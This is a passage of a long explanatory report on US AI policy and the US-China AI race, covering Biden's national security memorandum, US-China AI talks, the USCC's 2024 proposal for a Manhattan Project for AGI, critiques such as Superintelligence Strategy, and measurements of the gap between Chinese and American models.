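Geoffrey Gertz of CNAS worried about how other countries saw the US pursuit of leadership. American limits on chip exports had already made several governments fear that the US alone would decide who could have advanced AI, and some were trying to build their own so that they would depend less on the US. He welcomed Biden's promise of worldwide benefits but warned against using export controls to "hoard AI capabilities". His criticism shows a conflict between Biden's objectives, because restricting other countries' access to AI makes it harder to persuade them to adopt US rules.

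Sam Bresnick of CSET questioned whether the government was competing over the right thing. He pointed out that Biden never specified what the most advanced models would allow the military to do. The models might help with logistics and battlefield decisions, but these uses were largely unproven, and the memorandum did not discuss the smaller models that can run on drones.

Others thought the government was rushing to adopt unreliable products. Meredith Whittaker, who had criticised the NSCAI in 2021, published a paper that week with colleagues at the AI Now Institute. They warned that commercial AI tools made too many errors for national security work, and that training them could expose Americans' personal data. When a Defense One reporter summarised the paper on the press call, the officials answered that agencies would have to approve each system for its purpose, and that they were starting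 with pilots and experiments.

Castro wanted more emphasis on rivalry with China. He praised the memorandum for taking seriously the threat of "losing the global AI race", a phrase Biden had not used. He mainly complained that Biden ignored American antitrust regulators, whose cases against technology companies and investigations of chipmakers he thought would help China pull ahead. He dismissed the plans for international rules as "more aspirational than practical", because China was unlikely to listen and the European Union already had stricter laws.

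The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who was advising Trump's transition team, was harsher about Biden's AI policy in general. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, he called his discussions with the administration "absolutely horrifying" and feared that the administration would leave AI in the hands of a few big companies. Sullivan remembered their conversation as friendlier. He told Axios that Andreessen had urged him to think about the benefits as well as the dangers of other countries using American AI, which Sullivan considered "a very fair point".

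### Talking to China

While the administration was restricting chips and drafting the memorandum, it was trying to discuss AI's dangers with Beijing. Biden and Xi Jinping agreed at Woodside, California, in November 2023 that experts from their governments should meet. The Japan Times (2024) reported that about nine officials from each side talked for seven hours at a Geneva hotel in May 2024.

According to *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (Watson, 2024), Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American side. Chhabra, who was discussing shared dangers with the Chinese officials, was also one of the architects of the chip controls.

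The two governments published separate accounts. Watson wrote that the Americans had raised the misuse of AI, "including by the PRC". PBS's *In first AI dialogue, US cites misuse of AI by China* reported that the Chinese had complained of American "restrictions and pressure". In the Los Angeles Times's *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), four attendees recalled that the Chinese had treated the danger of runaway AI as almost theoretical and quickly changed the subject to export controls.

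Sullivan told the newspaper that Beijing naturally sees any American proposal to limit a technology as "a trap". The suspicion was understandable, because the Biden administration was openly trying to keep China behind in AI, and an agreement on mutual restraint could have served the same purpose.

In August 2024, Jake Sullivan told journalists in Beijing that the two sides were working towards another round of talks, and that the United States would continue to keep advanced technology from China where US security required it (Sullivan, 2024, *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan in Press Conference*). No second round took place under Biden. Sullivan urged Trump's incoming team to continue the talks, but found it uninterested. The governments did not agree to new talks until May 2026, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026).

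The diplomacy produced one joint statement, in Lima in November 2024, when Biden and Xi agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Sullivan told reporters there that he saw no imminent risk of anyone giving AI control of nuclear weapons. He was more concerned about two nuclear powers with advanced AI being unable to agree on "basically anything" in these areas.

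The statement was a small step, since the leaders announced no inspections and did not define human control, and the United States had already adopted a similar rule for itself in the October framework. Sullivan called it "the lowest of low hanging fruit" in The Wire China's *Jake Sullivan on Keeping Ahead of China* (2026), but said it had still taken a year to negotiate. In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026), he attributed the difficulty partly to Russia. Russia had opposed similar wording in international bodies, so China had to break with a partner to accept it.

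The talks do not prove that the administration had rejected the race framing, since Washington and Moscow negotiated limits on nuclear weapons while continuing to build them. But an official who put speed above every other aim would have had little reason to spend a year negotiating that sentence.

### "Nothing else matters"

With three days left in office, Sullivan telephoned two Axios columnists. Their article is the bluntest account of what Biden's officials thought about China and AI, but it mixes his words with theirs:

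| Words in the article | Whose they are |
|---|---|
| The next few years will decide "whether China or America prevails in the AI arms race" | The reporters', summarising Sullivan |
| An American failure could be "dramatic, and dramatically negative" | Sullivan's |
| "We need to both beat China on the technology" and shape global rules for it | The reporters', distilling Sullivan |
| "I personally am not an AI doomer" | Sullivan's |
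| "We've got to manage the downside risks" | Sullivan's |
| "Every move, every risk was calculated to keep China from beating us" | The reporters', on private talks with other officials |
| "Nothing else matters, they basically said" | The reporters', on the same private talks |

Sullivan does not mention China in any of the sentences Axios quotes. He comes closest when he recounts Andreessen's argument that AI should run on "American rails" and not on "some other country's rails". "Nothing else matters" is the reporters' impression of conversations with unnamed members of what they call Biden's "high command", and their use of "basically" suggests that nobody said exactly that.

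Their impression that every one of these conversations came back to China is still some evidence, and the former officials who later spoke to the Carnegie Endowment also gave the AI race as a reason for the chip controls. It's reasonable to conclude that China was the administration's first concern. But the administration also pursued the Lima statement and let Chinese companies rent advanced chips from American cloud providers, which does not fit a literal reading of "nothing else matters."

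Sullivan has since used the language of a race. When the host of The Cognitive Revolution asked him about export controls, he wondered who would develop AGI first and said, "I would like to see The United States win that race." Later in the interview he said he did not expect an "end state where one side just wins and the other side loses". He thought that even if one country reached AGI first, both would still have to live alongside each other as major powers. He called their competition a "chronic condition" that no grand bargain could end.

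## What was the 2024 proposal for a Manhattan Project for AGI?

On 19 November 2024, two weeks after Trump won back the presidency, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) asked Congress for a government programme to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), modelled on the Manhattan Project, the American effort that produced the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. The USCC wanted Congress to fund a race, whereas the NSCAI had wanted America to win a competition in AI and Biden's memorandum had avoided the word "race".

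All 12 members of the USCC, six chosen by each party's leaders in Congress, voted to approve its *2024 Report to Congress*, the chairman, Robin Cleveland, and the vice chair, Reva Price, wrote in the report. The commissioners made 32 recommendations, marked ten as the most important and listed the AGI programme first. But they were voting on the whole report, which also dealt with Taiwan, Hong Kong and unsafe consumer goods, so a commissioner with doubts about AGI could still have voted yes.

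The idea came from Michael Kuiken, a former national security adviser to Chuck Schumer, the Democrat who appointed him to the commission. In Axios' *U.S.-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025), Kuiken recalled proposing it to his fellow commissioners. Its best-known advocate was Jacob Helberg, a Republican Speaker's appointee who later joined Trump's State Department.

### What the commissioners asked for

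The USCC's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024) recommended that Congress set up and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. It defined AGI as AI that is "as good as or better than" people in every kind of thinking, and also wrote that it would "surpass the sharpest human minds" whatever the task.

Congress would first give the executive branch "broad multiyear contracting authority" and funding for contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies "and others". Congress normally provides money a year at a time, so it is hard for an agency to promise a company steady business. A multiyear contract gives the company a reason to build something expensive, such as a data centre, before the government has paid for all of it.

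Congress would also tell the defense secretary to give a "DX Rating" to "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem" under the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, which the government uses to have its orders filled first. Most Pentagon orders have the lower DO rating, and a supplier that cannot deliver everything on time must fill them before ordinary customers' orders. DX orders take priority over DO orders. Companies generally have to accept rated orders, wilful refusal is a crime, and customers cannot sue over the resulting delays. The Pentagon reserves DX for a few programmes, such as its submarine-launched Trident nuclear missiles.

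An AGI data centre with this rating could therefore get its electrical transformers before hospitals and most of the armed forces. But a priority rating is only useful if few buyers have it. The commissioners did not say which "items" they meant, and the AI ecosystem could include chips, cables, cooling equipment and gas turbines. If the Pentagon rated all of them DX, AI companies would compete with each other and with the missile programmes for priority. The rating would also do little to relieve the shortage of Nvidia's best chips, the scarcest item, because TSMC makes them in Taiwan, where American priority rules do not bind its factories.

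The commissioners gave no budget or timetable for the AGI programme, and did not say which agency should run it or who would own the finished system. They also set no safety conditions, such as tests a system would have to pass or a plan for keeping it under human control. They were much more specific in their recommendation on export controls, where they asked for a task force with its own budget and staff, named the departments that should sit on it, and gave BIS 30 days to tell Congress about certain licences.

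### The evidence about China

The recommendation comes at the front of a chapter on new technologies. The chapter's AI section runs to about 27 pages, and the commissioners do not mention AGI in any of them. They divide the competition into building blocks and conclude that the United States leads in most:

| Building block | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Nvidia and AMD dominate design | About five years behind the leaders in mass-producing the best logic chips |
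| Cloud computing | Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold 67% of the world market | Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei hold about 8% |
| AI models | In the lead, according to most experts | One to two years behind by some estimates, close to OpenAI's GPT-4 by some measures |
| Data | Higher quality, from more varied users | More on people's daily behaviour, including from surveillance cameras |
| Top 2% of AI researchers, by where they worked in 2022 | 57% | 12% |

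Some of the trends in the chapter do support a sense of urgency. China's share of the top 2% of researchers had been under 3% in 2019. According to one estimate the commissioners cite, China's state-led spending on its chip industry had passed $150 billion since 2014, and a fund had just raised $47.5 billion more. Yet the commissioners judged that China was unlikely to catch up on its own in mass-producing high-end AI chips, at least with current technology.

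The Chinese aims the commissioners describe are mostly commercial and military. They cite the 2017 plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 and a 2024 "AI+" initiative to bring AI into ordinary industries. They also say the Chinese army wants AI for drones, for sorting intelligence and for spreading disinformation. An army can want all of these without trying to build a machine that matches people at every mental task. The commissioners twice describe China as reacting to Western breakthroughs, first when a Google program beat the best Chinese player of the board game Go in 2017, and again when OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022. These reactions fit a country trying to catch up at least as well as one racing ahead.

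The chapter drew on the commission's hearing of 1 February 2024. The transcript, *Current and Emerging Technologies in U.S.-China Economic and National Security Competition*, lists seven commissioners but not Kuiken, so he had probably not yet taken his seat. Helberg opened the hearing by saying that "parity means the West is losing" and that "technology dominance should be our north star". He reasoned that China has four times as many people as the United States, so equal technology could give it an economy four times as large. This argument for a permanent lead in productivity does not depend on AGI.

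The USCC's agenda lists nine witnesses, from think tanks, a law firm, a data company, a cybersecurity firm and a commission on biotechnology. None came from a company building general-purpose AI models. Three dealt mainly with AI in China, its military uses or its funding, while others discussed batteries, biotechnology and quantum computing.

Jacob Stokes, a China analyst, was one of the three. In his written testimony, CNAS's *Military Artificial Intelligence, the People’s Liberation Army, and U.S.-China Strategic Competition* (2024), he expected AI to bring mostly "incremental and narrow" changes to China's armed forces in the near and middle term, but thought some later changes could be "revolutionary and general". He also warned that China kept its military work so secret that a breakthrough might one day surprise the United States.

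Ngor Luong, who studies Chinese investment in AI, told the commissioners that Beijing's investment funds suffered from corruption, waste and poor coordination, and that the amount they raised had fallen by 35% in 2022. Her first recommendation was for "accurate, evidence-based assessments of China's technological power". Luong and Stokes gave the commission good reasons to watch China closely, but neither described anything close to a Chinese Manhattan Project.

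The witnesses often had little public information, and the commissioners were willing to make assumptions where it was missing. Helberg asked whether the Chinese army was training AI models to improve its propaganda against Americans. Nathan Beauchamp-Mustafaga of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, could not point to any published Chinese research showing this, though it would not have surprised him. Stokes thought it "prudent to assume" that the army was doing so. Michael Wessel, who chaired the hearing with Helberg, made a broader and stronger assumption when discussing Chinese use of Americans' data, saying that "if we can think of it, they have thought of it".

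The commission may have had other evidence, since Cleveland and Price wrote that it had also received classified briefings and that some of what it learned could go into a secret annex. The subjects they gave as examples included Hong Kong, Taiwan and China's overhead surveillance. They did not mention AI, but they did not give a full list.

### Garrison Lovely's objections

Helberg told Reuters on the day of publication that "China is racing towards AGI" and that Americans had to take it "extremely seriously", as Tong reported in *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*. The freelance journalist Garrison Lovely looked for evidence of this the same day. In *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* (2024), he wrote that the commissioners mentioned AGI only a handful of times in 793 pages, always when recommending that America race to build it. Helberg did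 not reply to his request for comment.

Lovely's strongest point was that a commission whose job was to study China had made a claim about China and offered nothing to support it. He did not deny that China was trying to build AGI. He miscounted the endnotes, giving 344 for the whole report when the technology chapter alone has more, but he was right that the AI section contains no evidence of a Chinese AGI programme.

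Lovely thought the State Council's public 2017 plan described ordinary industrial growth. Its target of 1 trillion yuan for the core AI industry in 2030 was only a little above a commercial forecast for China's AI market that year. A government that expected to have a machine as capable as any human would presumably have hoped for more. Lovely left out the plan's larger target of 10 trillion yuan for related industries, but that was also an industrial target.

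A reader using the name Seth replied that a statement from 2017 was almost useless as a guide to what Chinese leaders privately wanted in 2024, because nearly everyone had changed their minds about AI since. Lovely agreed that it was not the best evidence, but he thought it telling that the commission had looked for evidence of a race to AGI and found none. However, the commission's AI section never mentions AGI, which suggests that it did not look very hard and makes the lack of evidence less telling.

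Lovely also found mistakes about AI itself. The commissioners referred to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed, called OpenAI "a closed model" when it is a company, and wrote that generative AI can "transmit algorithms into text", which is meaningless. Seth thought these errors were beside the point, because a person can misname a chatbot and still be right that AGI would matter enormously. That is true, and the errors are not evidence about China either. But they are a reason to trust the commissioners less about whether AGI was close enough for a crash programme to reach.

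The definition of AGI caused a more practical problem. Lovely pointed out that a system "as good as" people differs from one that would "surpass" the best of them at everything. An AI that equalled an average accountant or programmer might meet the first test years before any system met the second, and an official running the programme would not know whether to declare success or ask Congress for more money.

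Finally, Lovely compared the proposal to the Cold War "missile gap", as The Nation had done with the NSCAI's report in 2021, and noted that the Soviet Union turned out to have four long-range missiles. The comparison fits the USCC's proposal better than the NSCAI's report, which had at least cited some evidence for its warning. Lovely feared that a government that announced a race on weak evidence could start a real one. Seth, who disagreed with much of the article, shared that fear. He thought China was probably not racing yet and might start because of what Washington did.

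### What the commissioners said in reply

In February 2025 Kuiken gave Axios a different kind of argument, for acting without proof. He said he had told his colleagues to expect that they might at any moment be "surprised at how advanced China is", and he did not want to wait for the intelligence agencies to discover that China was further ahead than anyone had thought. His warning that intelligence might come too late suggests that he had not based the proposal on secret intelligence about a Chinese AGI programme.

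Recent events partly supported him. In January the Chinese company DeepSeek had released R1, a model that came close to the best American ones at reasoning. The release surprised many people in Washington, and would have surprised anyone who had relied on the USCC's estimates of a one- or two-year gap. DeepSeek's success showed that Chinese engineers were good, but the company was private, and R1 was not evidence that Beijing had told it to build AGI.

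Kuiken's argument is hard to refute, but this is a weakness, because China might be secretly ahead in almost any technology and Congress cannot start a crash programme for each of them. To justify singling out AGI, he also needed to argue that being second would be disastrous. Helberg came close to saying so when he told Reuters that the countries first to exploit rapid technological change "can often cause shifts in the global balance of power". His claim fits the historical record, but something that only often happens is a weak basis for the commission's first recommendation.

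When Axios asked about the danger that people might lose control of AGI, Kuiken answered that he would rather the American government had it, and would "take American democracy over the Chinese government any day of the week". This answer addressed who should control AGI rather than whether anyone could. He conceded there were "definitely risks along the way". Randall Schriver, by then the commission's vice chair, said he did not think the Trump administration was "completely allergic to regulations". He was more worried about Americans being "asleep at the switch as China surged ahead".

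### How well does the comparison fit?

Kuiken defended the name by pointing out that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme both worked through contracts with industry. For the Manhattan Project, DuPont built the plutonium reactors at Hanford, Washington, and subsidiaries of Eastman Kodak and Union Carbide ran uranium plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. The DX rating also has a wartime precedent. In September 1942 General Leslie Groves, the army engineer in charge, obtained the government's highest priority rating, AAA, for his orders.

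The government's role was very different, though. Groves ran the Manhattan Project for the government, its only customer, which owned the plants and everything they made. Few private investors would have paid for an atomic bomb. In 2024 private companies were already trying to build AGI, and Amazon, Microsoft, Google's parent company and Meta together spent more than $200 billion on data centres and other equipment that year. The government was one of many customers. It could have bought more, but it would have been joining an effort that companies had started for their own purposes.

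Secrecy was also central to the 1940s project. Most of its workers did not know what they were making, and Congress funded it without most members knowing its purpose. AI companies sell their models to the public, publish some of their methods and hire researchers from around the world, including China. The USCC complained in the same chapter that Chinese companies were building on freely available American models. But its recommendation contained no security measures, so a public programme could have paid for advances that China then copied. Even under Groves's secrecy, the Soviet Union had spies inside the project, and it tested its own bomb in 1949. Seth made the same point to Lovely.

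The Manhattan Project's scientists knew they had to make enough uranium or plutonium and bring it together quickly enough to explode, and in July 1945 they tested a device in the New Mexico desert. There is no agreed test for whether a system is AGI. Progress comes in steps, each with its own uses, and people can disagree for years about whether the final one has been reached, so it would be difficult to know when a race to AGI was over or who had won.

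The comparison is also awkward for its supporters. American leaders started the Manhattan Project largely because they feared that Germany would get the bomb first. By late 1944, American investigators following the army across Europe had found that the German effort was small and years behind. The fear was reasonable in 1941, when scientists knew that fission had been discovered in Germany but not what German physicists were doing with it. Kuiken would say that America is in the same position with China. Someone who agreed with Lovely would reply that America was the only serious competitor in the race against Germany, and that the race left the world with nuclear weapons anyway.

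As written, the USCC's two steps were fairly ordinary industrial policy, though the wartime name made them sound like a response to an emergency. They would have given AI companies government contracts and higher priority for equipment, but would not have created anything like Los Alamos, the secret laboratory where scientists designed the bomb. When Reuters asked how government and industry might work together, Helberg suggested faster permits for data centres, which Biden had already told officials to pursue in his memorandum. Helberg was then an adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, which sells data and AI software to the government. OpenAI, which stood to gain more than Palantir, had called for public money for AI only a week earlier.

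### "Superintelligence Strategy"

In March 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former chairman of the NSCAI and one of the people who had done most to spread the idea of an AI competition, came out against the proposal's central idea. He wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* with Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI. They defined superintelligence as AI far better than people at nearly all mental tasks. They argued that a Manhattan Project to build it would rest on the bad assumption that China would do nothing in response.

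They argued that Chinese leaders would have a strong reason to stop the project before it finished. If it succeeded, the United States might gain lasting power over China, which no weapon had ever given it. If the Americans lost control of what they had built, China would be in danger along with everyone else. China could use spies to tamper with a training run, use hackers to cut a data centre's power or cooling or, as a last resort, bomb the data centre.

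Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang thought that the United States would do the same to a Chinese project. They called the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War idea that neither superpower would start a nuclear war it could not survive. They thought each side could already sabotage the other's AI, which would discourage both from trying to seize a monopoly. A huge government project would be hard to hide, and rivals would know exactly what to attack.

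*Superintelligence Strategy* accepted that China was a serious competitor but rejected an all-out sprint to superintelligence. It recommended that the United States make more chips at home, keep advanced chips away from terrorists and other dangerous buyers, and admit more foreign AI scientists, a step the NSCAI had also recommended.

Their theory is weak where it compares AI with nuclear weapons. A country can see missiles coming, but it is much harder to tell from outside whether a data centre is training a dangerous model or an ordinary commercial one. If the two governments disagree about which models are dangerous, one may attack when the other thinks it has done nothing unusual. Sabotage may also only delay a company that has copies of its work elsewhere. And if Beijing would sabotage an American government project to prevent superintelligence, it has the same reason to sabotage a private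 one.

With a government project, the state declares its intention to get AGI. A company that builds AGI may want to sell it, and Chinese leaders can at least hope to buy or copy it. But the USCC proposed, in a report about competition with China, that the American state race to "acquire" AGI, with the Pentagon giving the project's equipment priority. Beijing could hardly read that as a commercial plan. The USCC did not discuss how China might respond, so its case for speed was incomplete even for readers who shared its fears.

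### What became of the proposal

In February 2025 the commissioners were still presenting their report to Congress and the new administration. Axios reported that lawmakers were mostly busy with a large budget bill. Congress did not create the AGI programme that year. It took a much more cautious step in the defence act that Trump signed in December 2025, where it directed the Pentagon to set up a committee on advanced AI, including AGI, to consider how the armed forces should assess it, use it and manage its risks.

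One likely reason is that the companies did not need Congress to pay for the race. In January 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced plans at the White House to invest up to $500 billion in American data centres. They needed land, electricity and permits more urgently than contracts, and a president could help with some of those without new legislation.

The executive branch later continued the Manhattan Project comparison. On 24 November 2025, Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order and called for an effort comparable to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. He put the Energy Department in charge, whose national laboratories include Los Alamos and Oak Ridge, both of which began in the Manhattan Project. He also said America was in a race for dominance in AI.

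The mission has a different purpose from the USCC's proposal. Trump told the department to connect its supercomputers and scientific data in one platform and use AI there to speed up research in fields such as nuclear energy, new materials and biotechnology. The department is to use AI models, including some developed by private companies, as scientific tools. Trump did not mention AGI, and the department is not trying to build a machine that can do everything a person can.

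Genesis is also more specific than the USCC's plan, though smaller. Trump gave the department 60 days to list at least 20 scientific challenges and 270 days to show the platform working on at least one of them. But the order included no new money and no DX rating for the mission.

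## Was China in fact racing?

The USCC asked Congress to fund a race to AGI without offering evidence that China was racing. Researchers outside the commission have since compared Chinese plans, budgets and models with American ones. They have found that China is a strong competitor, but have seen very little sign that its government is trying to reach AGI first.

### A strong competitor with less money

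China produced more AI research than any other country. Stanford's AI Index for 2025 credited it with about 23% of the world's AI publications in 2023 and nearly 70% of AI patents. Patents are a poor guide to quality, though, and American institutions contributed to more of the 100 most cited papers than Chinese ones did.

Chinese laboratories also built large models early. In June 2021 the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a government-backed research institute, announced Wu Dao 2.0, which had 1.75 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), ten times as many as OpenAI's GPT-3. But size alone doesn't make a model good, and no Chinese company had a rival ready when ChatGPT came out in 2022. Stanford counted 40 notable models from American organisations in 2024 and 15 from Chinese ones.

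Private investors put $109 billion into American AI companies that year and $9.3 billion into Chinese ones. These figures exclude Chinese state money, much of which went into chip factories, and what large companies spent from their own revenue, which in America was even larger.

Members of Congress often heard the opposite. Alexandr Wang of Scale AI told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States, according to Transformer. His figure and Senator Mike Rounds's later ratio of ten to one are possible only if they exclude private spending.

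### What Beijing wanted from AI

China's leaders mentioned AGI before 2025. In April 2023, five months after ChatGPT's release, the Politburo, one of the Communist Party's highest bodies, called for attention to the development of AGI and to its risks. The next month, Beijing's city government published measures to promote AGI. But the Chinese term is ambiguous. The publication Transformer translates it more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which could describe ChatGPT.

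Later national plans were mostly about using AI in the economy. The AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive AI strategy, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. Its goals were to spread AI through existing industries, raise growth and cope with an ageing population. The country's top economic planning body compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, technologies that many countries came to share.

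In its Five-Year Plan of March 2026, China promised to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Transformer took the cautious wording as a sign that Beijing had not committed to any approach. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, saw signs in the same plan that China was moving towards a push for AGI. Both could be right, since a government can become more interested in a goal before it decides how to pursue it.

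In *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*, a 2025 essay for The Wire China, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, wrote that most of the influential advisers to China's leaders were not convinced AGI was close. The advisers considered current methods a promising step, but probably not enough. The top leaders had not made AGI a national priority, and it was unclear whether they wanted it.

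Chinese company founders were more ambitious. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have said they want to build AGI, but they had much less money than their American rivals. Zhipu has raised about $2 billion, including from its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone has invested $13 billion in OpenAI. Some leading Chinese scientists also doubt the American method of training ever larger language models. Zhu Songchun, who runs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, think AGI will need a body that can act in the physical world.

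Some state money did go to AGI research, including to Zhu's institute, which Beijing's city government supports. But Transformer found no concerted effort by the national government to pool the country's computing power, which a state project on the American model would need. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1 trillion yuan investment in AI and robotics as a sign of official interest. The Bank of China, a state-owned commercial bank, announced the investment, which suggests industry financing more than a programme to build AGI.

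In 2017, long before the USCC proposed an American AGI project, Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company would need billions in public money to compete with it. The New Yorker, which Transformer cites, reported that one official later decided the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch".

### Reading intentions in a closed system

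None of this rules out a secret project. China's leaders do not have to explain their budgets to an independent legislature or a free press, and they could redirect private companies faster than an American president could. In his widely read 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner warned that China would be "a formidable adversary" if the Communist Party mobilised, but he did not claim that China was already racing at full strength.

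Beijing's policy of military-civil fusion is also a good reason to see China's commercial AI as a military matter. CSET examined 343 AI contracts that Chinese military units and state defence companies published in 2020. It estimated that the armed forces were spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI and found that most suppliers were private technology companies. American officials could therefore reasonably expect a good Chinese model to reach China's military.

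Technology theft is another reason for concern. In March 2024 American prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, with stealing hundreds of confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres while he secretly worked with two Chinese companies. A jury convicted him of economic espionage in January 2026. Chinese officials seem to fear similar losses. Amadori and colleagues cite a report that officials warned China's AI leaders not to travel to the United States, partly because Americans might press them for secrets.

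The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) takes the rivalry between the governments as a fact, describing "two barely controlled AI races", one among a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers. China's stated aim of becoming the world's primary AI innovation centre by 2030 supports him if "race" means a contest for technological leadership.

But one would expect military use, theft and the 2030 target from any ambitious rival, even one with no interest in AGI. A secret AGI project would also need many advanced chips, which China has struggled to buy or make. Chinese companies have also released many of their best models with open weights, so anyone can download and run them. If the Chinese government had believed that the first country to build AGI would rule the world, it would have had good reason to stop these releases.

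If the United States underestimates China, a breakthrough could take it by surprise, but overestimating China could also do harm. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) warns that the leaders of an American project could take dangerous risks because they wrongly believe a rival is close behind. It cites evidence that Western observers have tended to overestimate Chinese progress, and recommends spending heavily on intelligence about that progress. Gathering intelligence is a better response to uncertainty than assuming the worst, as several USCC commissioners did at their 2024 hearing.

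### Did the race begin as a fiction?

In late 2017, a few months after China released its plan, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* that talk of a race could itself lead to careless development and conflict. They also looked for other ways to describe rapid progress that would encourage countries to work together. Their warning didn't depend on whether China was racing, since race rhetoric can have these effects either way.

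In 2025 Ó hÉigeartaigh went further. He wrote in *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, which Amadori and colleagues quote at length, that the story of a US-China contest for supremacy "began as, and in significant regards remains to date, a fiction". He pointed out that no country can race alone, and that almost nobody outside the West promoted the strong version of the story. Many of its promoters stood to gain from investment or looser regulation. He thought there was a real race to AGI, but mostly between American companies.

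His argument is convincing about AGI, but "fiction" is too strong a word for the wider competition. In 2017, China's State Council called AI a new focus of international competition and wrote of building a first-mover advantage. The promoters' financial interests are a reason to check their claims, but a company can profit from a true warning. Alvin Graylin of the Asia Society takes a more moderate position in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, where he accepts that the competition and the risks are real but considers the story of one decisive race to AGI incomplete.

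Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, take a view close to Ó hÉigeartaigh's but more hedged. They do not see the level of secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race. Nor do they see China, at least in public, "obviously talking or behaving" as if it wants to reach superintelligence first. They also doubt that Washington has been racing consistently, since it has allowed Nvidia to sell China its powerful H200 chips under certain conditions. Two of the three had already argued in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that no such race was under way, though some people seemed to believe it had started.

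Most of their paper is about what would happen if both countries raced. The United States might lose. The race might also lead to war, because AI is harder to count than missiles and each side could overestimate its own strength. And people might lose control of AI, since it is quicker to build a powerful system without making it safe. The paper recommends that the two countries begin with joint safety research, which would improve the chances that whoever builds such a system first knows how to control it.

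*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argued that if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, a rival has every reason to stop the leader. Belief in that advantage therefore makes racing more dangerous as well as more attractive. *Superintelligence Strategy* made much the same argument about rivals three months later.

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist writing in the Perry World House collection, argues for reaching AGI faster. She thinks much of the danger comes from the long, uncertain period before AGI, when governments may misjudge each other, so a quicker arrival could make the world more stable. But this works only if both sides can tell when AGI has arrived, and there is no agreed test.

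### How far apart were the best models?

Good comparisons of American and Chinese models begin in 2023. Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single score for each model. It found that every model at the frontier between 2023 and the end of 2025 was American, and that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average.

Stanford's AI Index uses a ranking in which people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. The best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. The two countries have since swapped first place several times on that ranking, though never on Epoch's index in the period it covers. Voters may well prefer a model that writes pleasantly to one that can solve harder problems.

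Most recent measurements compare open-weight models with closed ones, which people can use only through the developer's service. Chinese companies make many of the best open-weight models, so this is a reasonable substitute for measuring China against the US, but it leaves out closed Chinese models such as Alibaba's Qwen3-Max.

The most recent figure comes from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), in which AI researcher Sebastian Raschka took the score of the best open-weight model and found the first day a publicly available closed model had matched it. *How far behind is open-source AI?* uses a similar method with a different index, while *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 tests.

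| Source | What it compares | Scores used | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese and American models, 2023–2025 | Many tests combined | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 |
| Epoch AI | Best open and closed models, from January 2026 | Many tests combined | 4 months on average |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Best open and closed models | 9 public and 8 private tests | 4–6 months on public tests, 8–10 on private ones |
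| *How far behind is open-source AI?* | Best open and closed models | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 9.8 months at its widest, 2.2 at its narrowest |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro and the closed models, 3 December 2026 | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | 93 days |

Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337 on the index Raschka used. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 64 days before Moonshot released Kimi's weights on 4 November. The lag grew by a day each day after that, reaching 93 days by the time of the comparison. By then Anthropic's newer Fable 5.2 was at 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the closed models, so China led the United States in open-weight models by about three months.

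The size of the gap depends heavily on the date. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on another Artificial Analysis index in October, three points below the leader (Willison 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Six weeks later, EconoTimes put it 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models on the same index.

The measured gap also depends on the test. *How far behind is open-source AI?* puts the widest gap in December 2024, with DeepSeek's V3, while *How far behind are open models?* puts the smallest gap a month later, with DeepSeek's R1. The larger gap on private tests matters because developers cannot train their models on questions they have never seen. However, Chinese companies do not seem to exaggerate more than American ones. SPAR (2026), a research programme, found that the scores laboratories reported were on average five percentage points higher than independent ones, with no significant difference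 between the two countries.

The best Chinese models were probably three to ten months behind the best American ones in 2026, and closer to three on published tests. The real gap may be larger, because these measurements cover only publicly available models, and American companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

### Would a lead last?

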